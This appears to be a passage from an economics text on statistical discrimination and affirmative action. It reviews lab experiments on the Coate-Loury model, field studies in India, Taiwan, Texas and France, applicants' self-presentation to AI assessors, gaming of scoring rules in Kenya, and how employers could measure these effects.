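Real groups seldom start equal, so some experiments put one group at a disadvantage and then remove it. In the first ten rounds of sessions that Anderson and colleagues describe, Fryer, Goeree and Holt gave green workers training costs between $0 and $0.50 and purple workers costs between $0.50 and $1. For the next 50 rounds, everyone's costs ranged from $0 to $1. The participants knew only that costs were random.

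In one session, the groups' positions reversed when training costs changed. Purple workers, who were used to high costs, found the new costs low and trained more, while green workers found them high and trained less. Employers then came to prefer purple workers for the rest of the session. The same reversal happened in a classroom. Coate and Loury's model can't produce this reversal because its workers compare the cost of training only with the return, not with past costs.

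In another session the original gap lasted. Purple workers again began to train more as soon as costs were equal, but employers took about ten rounds to hire more of them because they couldn't see whether the workers they rejected had trained. Four of the six employers treated the colours differently. Two hired green workers but not purple ones when test results were bad, and the other two did so when results were mixed. *Experience-Based Discrimination*, a later paper with the same title as the classroom study, models this kind of delay. In the model, an employer who has a good experience with a group hires more of its members and soon corrects any excessive optimism, but one who has a bad experience hires fewer and learns little more about them.

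In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) report a larger experiment that produced the lasting gap more reliably, with 268 participants in 15 sessions in California. For the first ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600, which was more than it was worth even to a purple worker certain of being hired. After that, it cost every worker 200. The game has no test, and the worker decides whether to train and the employer whether to hire without seeing each other's choice. Each gains by going ahead only if the other is at least two thirds likely to do the same.

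During the ten rounds after costs became equal, 86 percent of green workers and 61 percent of purple workers trained, according to Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), an earlier version of the paper. Employers hired 87 percent of the green workers they met and 57 percent of the purple ones. In the last of these rounds they hired 79 and 43 percent, so the gap wasn't closing. It probably lasted partly because trained purple workers had no test to prove their skill. Even so, 59 of the 67 purple workers trained at least once in these rounds, and 3 of the 15 sessions had no clear gap in hiring.

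### Paying employers to hire, then stopping

Dianat and colleagues next paid employers for each purple worker they hired, whether or not the worker had trained. The payment was 200 tokens in two versions and 900 in the third, which was enough to make hiring a purple worker profitable in every case. All versions ended with ten rounds without the payment. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for green workers and the second for purple.

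| | 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 200 tokens for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired before the subsidy | 89% / 52% | 90% / 54% | 83% / 63% |
| Hired during it | 73% / 70% | 72% / 86% | 69% / 85% |
| Hired afterwards | 72% / 42% | 78% / 52% | 71% / 63% |
| Trained before | 86% / 50% | 89% / 58% | 83% / 75% |
| Trained during | 76% / 65% | 78% / 69% | 74% / 88% |
| Trained afterwards | 80% / 48% | 83% / 59% | 80% / 67% |

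While it lasted, the subsidy removed purple workers' disadvantage in hiring, and more of them trained. The gap returned after the two shorter subsidies ended, and the very large payment was no better at preventing this than the small one.

Beliefs explain much of the relapse. Participants reported their beliefs in every round, and 85 percent of their choices were the best ones given those beliefs. During the two shorter subsidies, employers didn't become much more confident that purple workers had trained. Without the payment, their beliefs at the time would have led them to hire purple workers in only 42 and 47 percent of encounters. The employers in Coate and Loury's model would have updated their beliefs after each round.

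The design may have slowed this learning. Participants' screens showed each colour's average training rate since the first round, including the ten rounds in which training was not worthwhile for purple workers. By the end of the subsidies, the displayed rate for purple workers would have been about 41, 47 and 64 percent in the three versions, all below the two thirds needed for hiring to be profitable. Participants' beliefs about purple workers were more optimistic than these figures, but an employer who judges a group by its whole history will be slow to notice an improvement, as in Kim and Loury's model.

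Dianat and colleagues describe the 20-round subsidy as a partial exception because the hiring gap fell from 20 points before it to 8 points afterwards. However, employers hired 63 percent of purple workers both before and after the subsidy, so the gap narrowed only because they hired fewer green workers. The narrower gap is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting benefit than it sounds. The 2018 version leaves out sessions with no clear initial gap. In the remaining three sessions with the 20-round subsidy, the purple hiring rate rose from 66 to 76 percent. That rise could be chance, though employers' beliefs about purple workers improved significantly.

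Competition would probably have made the relapse worse. Dianat and colleagues used the reported beliefs to predict whom each employer would choose if she had to pick between a green and a purple worker. They predicted that a quarter of employers would choose the purple worker after the long subsidy, compared with at most 7 percent after the shorter ones.

This experiment can't test Coate and Loury's warning that paying employers to hire may discourage training. Unlike in their model, workers here gain most from training when they are sure of being hired, so anything that makes employers hire more also encourages training.

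### Testing the equal-rate requirement

Two other experiments tested Coate and Loury's equal-rate requirement, and at least one used the three-result test from their example. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the benign equilibrium, in which the requirement ends the stereotype. They had more trouble reproducing the patronizing equilibrium because more people trained than the theory predicts. They attribute this to a certainty effect, meaning that people pay extra to turn a likely gain into a sure one. In Coate and Loury's example, a minority worker who strongly dislikes the 11 percent risk of missing the job may train even though the course costs more than the expected loss from that risk.

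*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) also examines what happens when the requirement ends. The 90 participants, students in Melbourne, all played workers from the disadvantaged group, and a computer made the employers' decisions. Each played 10 rounds without the requirement, 15 with it and 10 after its removal, plus two practice rounds. The instructions didn't mention groups or quotas, so participants saw only that their chances of getting the job had changed. Each of the three settings had 30 participants. The table gives the predicted and then the observed share who trained.

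| What theory predicts for the requirement | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends the stereotype for good | 10% / 45% | 40% / 51% | 40% / 48% |
| It raises training only while it lasts | 10% / 41% | 20% / 36% | 10% / 31% |
| It lowers training while it lasts | 40% / 59% | 20% / 46% | 40% / 48% |

More people trained than predicted in every cell. The changes between columns are harder to interpret because training tended to decline over the rounds. After allowing for this decline, Feltovich and colleagues conclude that the requirement raised training in the first two settings, as predicted, and had no clear effect in the third.

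The third setting matters most because it tests the claim that equal hiring rates can reduce skills. The conclusion of no effect depends on how one adjusts for the decline in training. The raw share who trained fell from 59 to 46 percent, or from 63 to 38 percent in the last three rounds of each phase. Training was also significantly higher before the requirement than during it in a simpler estimate without separate time trends. Training increased after the requirement ended, whichever method one uses. On balance, these results give Coate and Loury's warning some support, though the share who trained stayed well above the predicted 20 percent.

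The second setting supports the theory less. Its raw share fell when the requirement began. After adjusting for the decline, Feltovich and colleagues found no sign of the predicted drop after the requirement ended.

### Why so many people train

The certainty effect can't explain all the extra training in Melbourne, because the largest excess came before the requirement, in the two settings where training gave only a one in ten chance of the job. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too optimistic, or may have tried harder because they knew researchers were watching.

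Ordinary mistakes could also account for part of the gap between predictions and results. Suppose people make the wrong choice a fifth of the time. If 10 percent ought to train, 26 percent will, because most people ought not to train and so most mistakes add to the number who do. If 75 percent ought to train, only 65 percent will. This fits the pattern across experiments, in which training far exceeded the low predictions in Melbourne and fell slightly short of the predicted 75 percent in Amsterdam. Mistakes could also explain why the share who trained in Melbourne fell gradually as the cost rose, when in theory everyone below a certain cost trains and nobody above it does.

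Extra training can weaken a stereotype if employers notice it. In the first Melbourne setting, 45 percent trained before the requirement, more than the 40 percent needed to justify hiring people with unclear results. The computer kept rejecting people with unclear results because its rule was fixed for those rounds. A human employer might have noticed the mistake, and the group could then have escaped the stereotype without any policy.

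This may be one reason complete collapse is rare in these experiments. In the Amsterdam, California and Melbourne averages, at least 31 percent of every group trained whenever training could pay. In the models, two groups settle at different training rates, but laboratory groups tend to stay between those rates.

### What students can tell us about careers

In these experiments, training means clicking a button. It costs at most a few dollars, takes no time and produces a result within about a minute. Participants in Amsterdam earned about €30 on average and those in California about $24. If a choice turns out badly, they can make a different one in the next round. Someone who spends three years on the wrong qualification can't, and may not learn for years what employers think of it. Groups in real labour markets are therefore probably slower to leave a bad equilibrium than groups of students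 with a shared record on their screens.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Skills usually have some value at other firms or give people satisfaction, so a real worker may train even if one employer seems unlikely to hire her. A firm that loses money by misjudging a group also has more reason to investigate than a student who loses a few cents. It is unclear whether many real employers are like the colour-blind ones in Amsterdam, who lost little by favouring equal treatment and had no history of prejudice towards purple workers to overcome.

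Feltovich and colleagues argue that the level of training in a laboratory needn't match the level outside, because they are interested in how it changes under a policy. That argument holds only if training exceeds the prediction by about the same amount under every policy. In their results, the excess ranges from 8 to 35 percentage points, and in the first two settings it was much larger before the requirement than during it. The direction of a change is therefore more credible than its size, and even the direction is uncertain when the predicted change is small.

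An experiment can resemble a career choice more closely if participants do real work. Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, paid students according to their rank in a mathematics exam and found that affirmative action increased average study effort among most of the disadvantaged students it was meant to help.

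## Compare the predictions with real applicants

Workers in the laboratory trained by clicking a button, and the researchers knew what each click cost. To test the same predictions on real applicants, a researcher needs a change in a selection rule that people heard about in time to respond. She also needs a measure of skill other than the score the rule uses, to tell training from gaming. Finally, she needs some idea of what the skill costs to acquire, to tell whether a group failed to respond because the return was low or because training was expensive.

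Few data sets contain everything needed to test the predictions. Private employers seldom publish a threshold, and they may change it at the same time as the pay or the job itself. They record job performance only for the people they hire, and nobody records what training would have cost the people who decided against it. The share of applicants with a qualification can also rise without anyone training, because people choose where to apply. Suppose 200 of a firm's 1,000 applicants hold a certificate, and the firm announces that certificates will count for more. If this attracts 150 more certificate holders who used to apply elsewhere, the share rises from 20 to about 30 percent. Researchers therefore have to follow everyone who might apply, which is easier for government jobs and university places than for a single firm.

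### Hiring: a freeze on government jobs in Tamil Nadu

Between November 2001 and July 2006, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu stopped most recruitment to its administrative posts because it was short of money. *The Long-Run Costs of Highly Competitive Exams for Government Jobs* (Mangal, 2022) uses the freeze to study how candidates react when an exam becomes much harder to pass. Vacancies in the affected posts fell by 86 percent, from about 2,100 a year to 300. For the posts it still advertised, the state offered about a quarter as many vacancies as before and received slightly more applications, so each vacancy had roughly four times as many applicants.

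Mangal compares male graduates in Tamil Nadu with those in other states, and men who were due to graduate during the freeze with older men surveyed before it began. Among those due to graduate during the freeze, the share with a job fell by 9 percentage points (confidence interval 2 to 12), from a base of 73 percent. Unemployment accounted for about half of the fall, and postgraduate study, which candidates often take up while they prepare for exams, for most of the rest. Men with too little schooling to sit the exams showed no such change.

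The lost vacancies can't explain a fall of this size, because they were at most 0.6 percent of a cohort's jobs. Pay among those who kept working rose by about 8 percent, which suggests that fewer people wanted ordinary jobs, not that employers offered fewer. The most likely explanation is that graduates spent longer preparing for the exams, though the surveys didn't record hours of study.

The models with a fixed number of places would have predicted the opposite. Even before the freeze, often fewer than one candidate in a hundred got a post, so the cut-off was probably far along the falling side of the response curve, where a further rise should discourage people. But those models assume that applicants know roughly what cut-off they will face. In Tamil Nadu nobody knew when the freeze would end, and anyone who stopped studying risked being out of practice when normal hiring resumed. Mangal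 adds that with fewer exams, overconfident candidates had fewer chances to learn that they weren't good enough.

On balance, the results suggest that the extra exam preparation had little value outside government. In household surveys from 2014 to 2019, the affected men were more likely to be out of work and less likely to be married or to head a household. Their households spent about 12 percent less per earner, although the confidence interval runs from a fall of 23 percent to a rise of 3 percent. The estimates for the men's own incomes are too imprecise to show whether they earned less. These results don't measure skill directly, and years without a job can damage a career even if someone learns a lot during them. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes an experiment that could help separate these explanations by testing whether private employers in India are less likely to call back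 applicants who have prepared for government exams.

Researchers can also infer costs and rewards from what candidates give up. Suppose someone forgoes $6,000 in wages to study for a job that she has a 2 percent chance of getting. She must value the job at $300,000 or more, unless she overestimates her chances. In *How Much Are Government Jobs in Developing Countries Worth?*, Mangal (2024) uses the search behaviour of 147 candidates in Pune to estimate that benefits other than the wage make up at least two thirds of a government job's value. A researcher who used only the salary would greatly underestimate the return to investing.

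### Hiring: regional quotas in Taiwan

Taiwan's government used to set quotas for its civil service exam based on the 1948 population of each province of mainland China, so descendants of migrants from some provinces had a better chance of passing than others. In 1962 it replaced the quotas with one rule for everyone. Xu and Adhvaryu (2024) use the difference in chances between groups, and its disappearance, to estimate the quotas' effects. They find that the incentives from preferential quotas increased human capital and improved people's long-run economic outcomes.

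This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing Coate and Loury's worry that preference in hiring weakens the incentive to learn, and the result goes against it. The two can be reconciled because the patronizing equilibrium arises when a group's threshold falls so low that unqualified people expect to be hired anyway. Candidates for an elite job with a difficult exam usually face a threshold so high that most of them have little hope, and lowering it somewhat makes study more worthwhile.

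Better odds encouraged investment in Taiwan, while worse odds seem to have encouraged it in Tamil Nadu. One reason may be that families could plan around Taiwan's long-standing quotas, whereas the Indian freeze was an interruption of unknown length. The studies also measure different things. A candidate who spends a fourth year on the same exam syllabus is investing more time, but may not be adding much skill.

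### Admissions: Texas and a mathematics contest

The best evidence that uses a measure of skill less tied to the selection score comes from schools. In June 2003, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Grutter v. Bollinger* allowed colleges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi to consider race in admissions again, while the law in other states didn't change. *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) compares students before and after the ruling, using school records from Texas and national data on the SAT, a college entrance test.

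After the ruling, the gaps between white and minority students narrowed in SAT scores, school grades, attendance and college applications. White students' SAT scores also rose, so Akhtari and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed because minority students improved. The attendance records are especially useful because students can raise a test score by practising test-taking tricks, but better attendance is hard to explain that way.

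What the students knew is less certain. Akhtari and colleagues count the newspaper articles that mentioned affirmative action on each day from 2002 to 2004, and mark the ruling and the events that led up to it. These counts measure press coverage, but many teenagers probably heard about the change from parents or teachers, who may also have changed their own behaviour. The estimates therefore include any response by families and schools as well as the students' own.

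Cotton, Hickman and Price's mathematics contest leaves less doubt on this point because the researchers set the rule themselves. They worked with pupils in grades 5 to 8 and tracked their use of a study website, so they could measure effort separately from exam results. Preferential treatment led most of the favoured pupils to study more. Most of them also did better in the exam, but performance fell among the most able.

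In Texas, by contrast, the gains were mostly among students in the top half of test scores. Both results make sense if, as in an earlier example, people make the most effort when the threshold is a moderate distance above their starting level, because lowering a distant threshold would then encourage effort and lowering a nearby one would reduce it. The ruling probably brought strong minority students in Texas closer to admission at selective colleges. The strongest of the favoured pupils in the mathematics contest may already have been close to a prize, so the preference let them make less effort.

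These results may not apply to an employer's own applicants. School study is useful for many later purposes, so a student who misses a place at college still keeps most of the benefit, while someone who trains for one firm's test and isn't hired may not. Colleges also differ in how selective they are, so students at many levels have a threshold worth aiming for, whereas a firm with a single pass mark motivates mainly the applicants near it.

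### How applicants present themselves to an AI

Applicants can respond to a rule much faster if they only have to describe themselves differently. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, of how people behave when they learn that an AI will assess them. In a pilot on the freelancing platform Upwork, they advertised the same event-planning job twice. One advert said that an AI would assess applications, and the other said that a person would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 148 who expected an AI averaged 4.41, and the 130 who expected a person averaged 4.02. The researchers alternated invitations between the adverts in batches, which isn't quite random assignment, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed to the gap.

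They found the same pattern in randomized online experiments. In one, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale up to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was going to assess them, 5.60 when a person was, and 5.85 when an AI was. In another, people applied to join a paid research pool by ranking eight attributes by how well each described them, and those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked the analytical attributes higher. The effect was smaller but didn't disappear when an AI did the early screening and a person made the final decision.

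The participants seem to have acted on a guess about what an AI looks for. When Goergen and colleagues asked some of them to write down why an algorithm might be able to judge emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human assessor. In most of the earlier models, applicants know the rule or learn it from experience, but here the participants responded to a rule they had imagined. An employer whose system valued intuition would have received misleading answers from people trying to score well.

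Such a shift could change who gets hired. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer required an analytical rating above 6, 27 percent of participants would pass only under AI assessment. This cut-off is only an example, although others gave similar patterns. People's answers also vary from one day to the next, so some would have crossed the cut-off even with the same assessor. Changing an answer on a questionnaire takes almost no effort, so we can't infer from these studies how people would respond if an AI assessed a skill that takes months to learn.

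There still seems to be no good evidence on whether people train for different skills after employers adopt AI screening or drop degree requirements. The effect of AI screening is hard to isolate because applicants gained AI tools in the same years as employers did, and the cover-letter evidence from Freelancer.com shows how quickly such tools can change what a score means. The effect of dropping degree requirements is hard to study because a firm can remove the word "degree" from its adverts and still prefer graduates. The return to a degree then hasn't changed, and students who suspect this have no reason to change their plans. Even if students believe the firm, a degree takes three or four years, so the full effect on enrolment and skills will take years to appear.

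### Measuring what it costs to change

Most work on strategic classification has assumed costs instead of measuring them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured them in Kenya with an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones. Kenyan lenders use such data to decide how much credit to offer, so the setting is closer to lending than to hiring, but the method would also work for features of a job application.

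Each week, the app offered participants a randomly chosen deal, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. With the quadratic cost from earlier, *C m*²/2, people keep going until one more action costs as much as it pays, which gives

*C* = payment per action / change in the number of actions

A small response to the payment therefore means a high cost. The table gives some of the estimates from Björkegren and colleagues' online appendix, which lists costs for more than 60 behaviours. The last column follows from the formula.

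| Behaviour | Estimated *C*, in US cents | Extra actions a week if each pays 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calling or hearing from someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

The researchers had estimated how hard each behaviour was to change, and they used these estimates to build decision rules that gave less weight to the easier ones. In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. It showed some of them the exact formula and let them try out different amounts of calling and texting on a set of sliders. Revealing the formula reduced the performance of the ordinary rules by 23 percent, but that of the adjusted rules by only 9 percent. For income, the ordinary rule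 counted incoming texts, which people could easily arrange, and the adjusted rule ignored them.

This is good evidence for the basic claim of Hardt and colleagues that a rule should take account of how hard each feature is to fake. The experiment has everything listed at the start of this section: a rule that people knew, a separate measure of income from a survey, and costs. But it covers only gaming. Nobody becomes much richer in a week by making more calls, so the experiment can't show whether a rule would lead people to improve. The phone data also explained only about 3 percent of the differences in income to begin with, and a hiring test that predicts performance better would have more accuracy to lose from gaming.

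Paying people at random is expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked them hypothetical questions about how they would respond to payments. The answers implied that making a call was 1.4 times as hard as sending a text, while the experiment's estimate was about 14 times. People had the order right but badly underestimated the difference. The researchers predict that a rule based on the survey would still achieve most of the improvement in guessing income. Once participants know the formula, the typical error in the payouts would be $3.88 with the ordinary rule, $3.64 with a rule based on the survey and $3.59 with one based on the experiment. For their measure of intelligence, the three rules would do about equally well. An employer who can't run an experiment could therefore learn something useful by asking applicants which parts of the application they would find easiest to change.

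### Supermarket cashiers and their managers

Expectations can also affect people after they are hired. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. A computer set the cashiers' shifts, so they worked with different managers on different days and could not choose between them. The researchers gave the managers an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links North African names with words about being bad at a job. They compared each cashier's work on days with more and less biased managers, and used the cashiers without African names to allow for some managers being worse at managing everyone.

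Under biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Averaged over all days, they served about 2 percent more customers than other cashiers, a difference that could be due to chance. On days with unbiased managers, they served 9 percent more. The average minority cashier ranked at the 53rd percentile overall and at the 79th on days with unbiased managers.

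Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably talked to minority cashiers less, so the cashiers made less effort. In a survey after their contracts ended, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers at all, and cashiers generally worked better under managers they remembered. The minority cashiers didn't report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers, so open hostility doesn't seem to be the reason.

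This differs from the self-confirming beliefs in Coate and Loury's model, where low expectations discourage people from acquiring a skill before they apply. A cashier has the same skills on Tuesday as on Monday, so any difference in her performance between the two days must come from how she works. The remedies also differ, because a better manager can raise performance the same day, whereas a lower hiring threshold has no effect on skills until people have heard of it and trained.

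The consequences for hiring may still look alike. If biased managers cause minority cashiers to perform worse, a firm that wants equal performance from everyone it hires will demand more from minority applicants. Glover and colleagues think the chain did this, because it would explain why minority cashiers performed just as well as the others on average and much better under unbiased managers. An auditor who compared only the averages would conclude that the firm held both groups to the same standard.

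### What an employer could measure

An employer with many sites can compare thresholds between them. She should choose at random which sites get a new threshold, announce it there, and leave enough time for people to train before the next round of hiring. She should also ask applicants at every site what score they think they need. If they can't name the new threshold, she can't infer their training costs from their failure to respond. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the qualification rate from 20 to 30 percent, she would need about 290 applicants under each threshold, and for a rise from 20 to 25 percent about 1,100. Assigning thresholds to whole sites raises these numbers, because applicants at the same site tend to resemble one another.

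The separate measure of skill could be a short work sample that plays no part in the hiring decision. People may not try hard at a task that doesn't count, so she could pay a small amount for good work. She should also give the task to some of the people she rejects, and ideally to some who thought about applying and didn't.

For questionnaires and recorded interviews, she could ask new staff the same questions a few months later, when nothing depends on the answers, and see how much their answers have changed. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2025) advises companies to tell candidates what the AI evaluates and to check regularly whether candidates' answers are becoming more alike.

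Vouchers can reveal training costs in the same way that payments did in Kenya. They could distinguish the two groups from an earlier section that look identical in an employer's records but have middle training costs of 4 and 6. At their threshold of 0.80, a voucher worth 1 would lead more people to train in the first group but not the second. The employer could offer vouchers of different values at random to students at a local college, regardless of group, and compare take-up between the groups. If only a few people receive them, the vouchers won't change the pool enough to affect the threshold.

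Finally, she should check how job performance varies with the manager before she uses performance to judge her threshold. If a rota assigns shifts, as it did in the French supermarkets, she can compare the same person's work under different managers. Suppose hires from one group serve 100 customers a day under some managers and 90 under others, while everyone else serves 95 under both. If the group splits its time evenly between the two kinds of manager, both groups would average 95, and she would see no difference. But changing how the second kind of manager treats the group could help each member serve up to 10 more customers a day when working under those managers.
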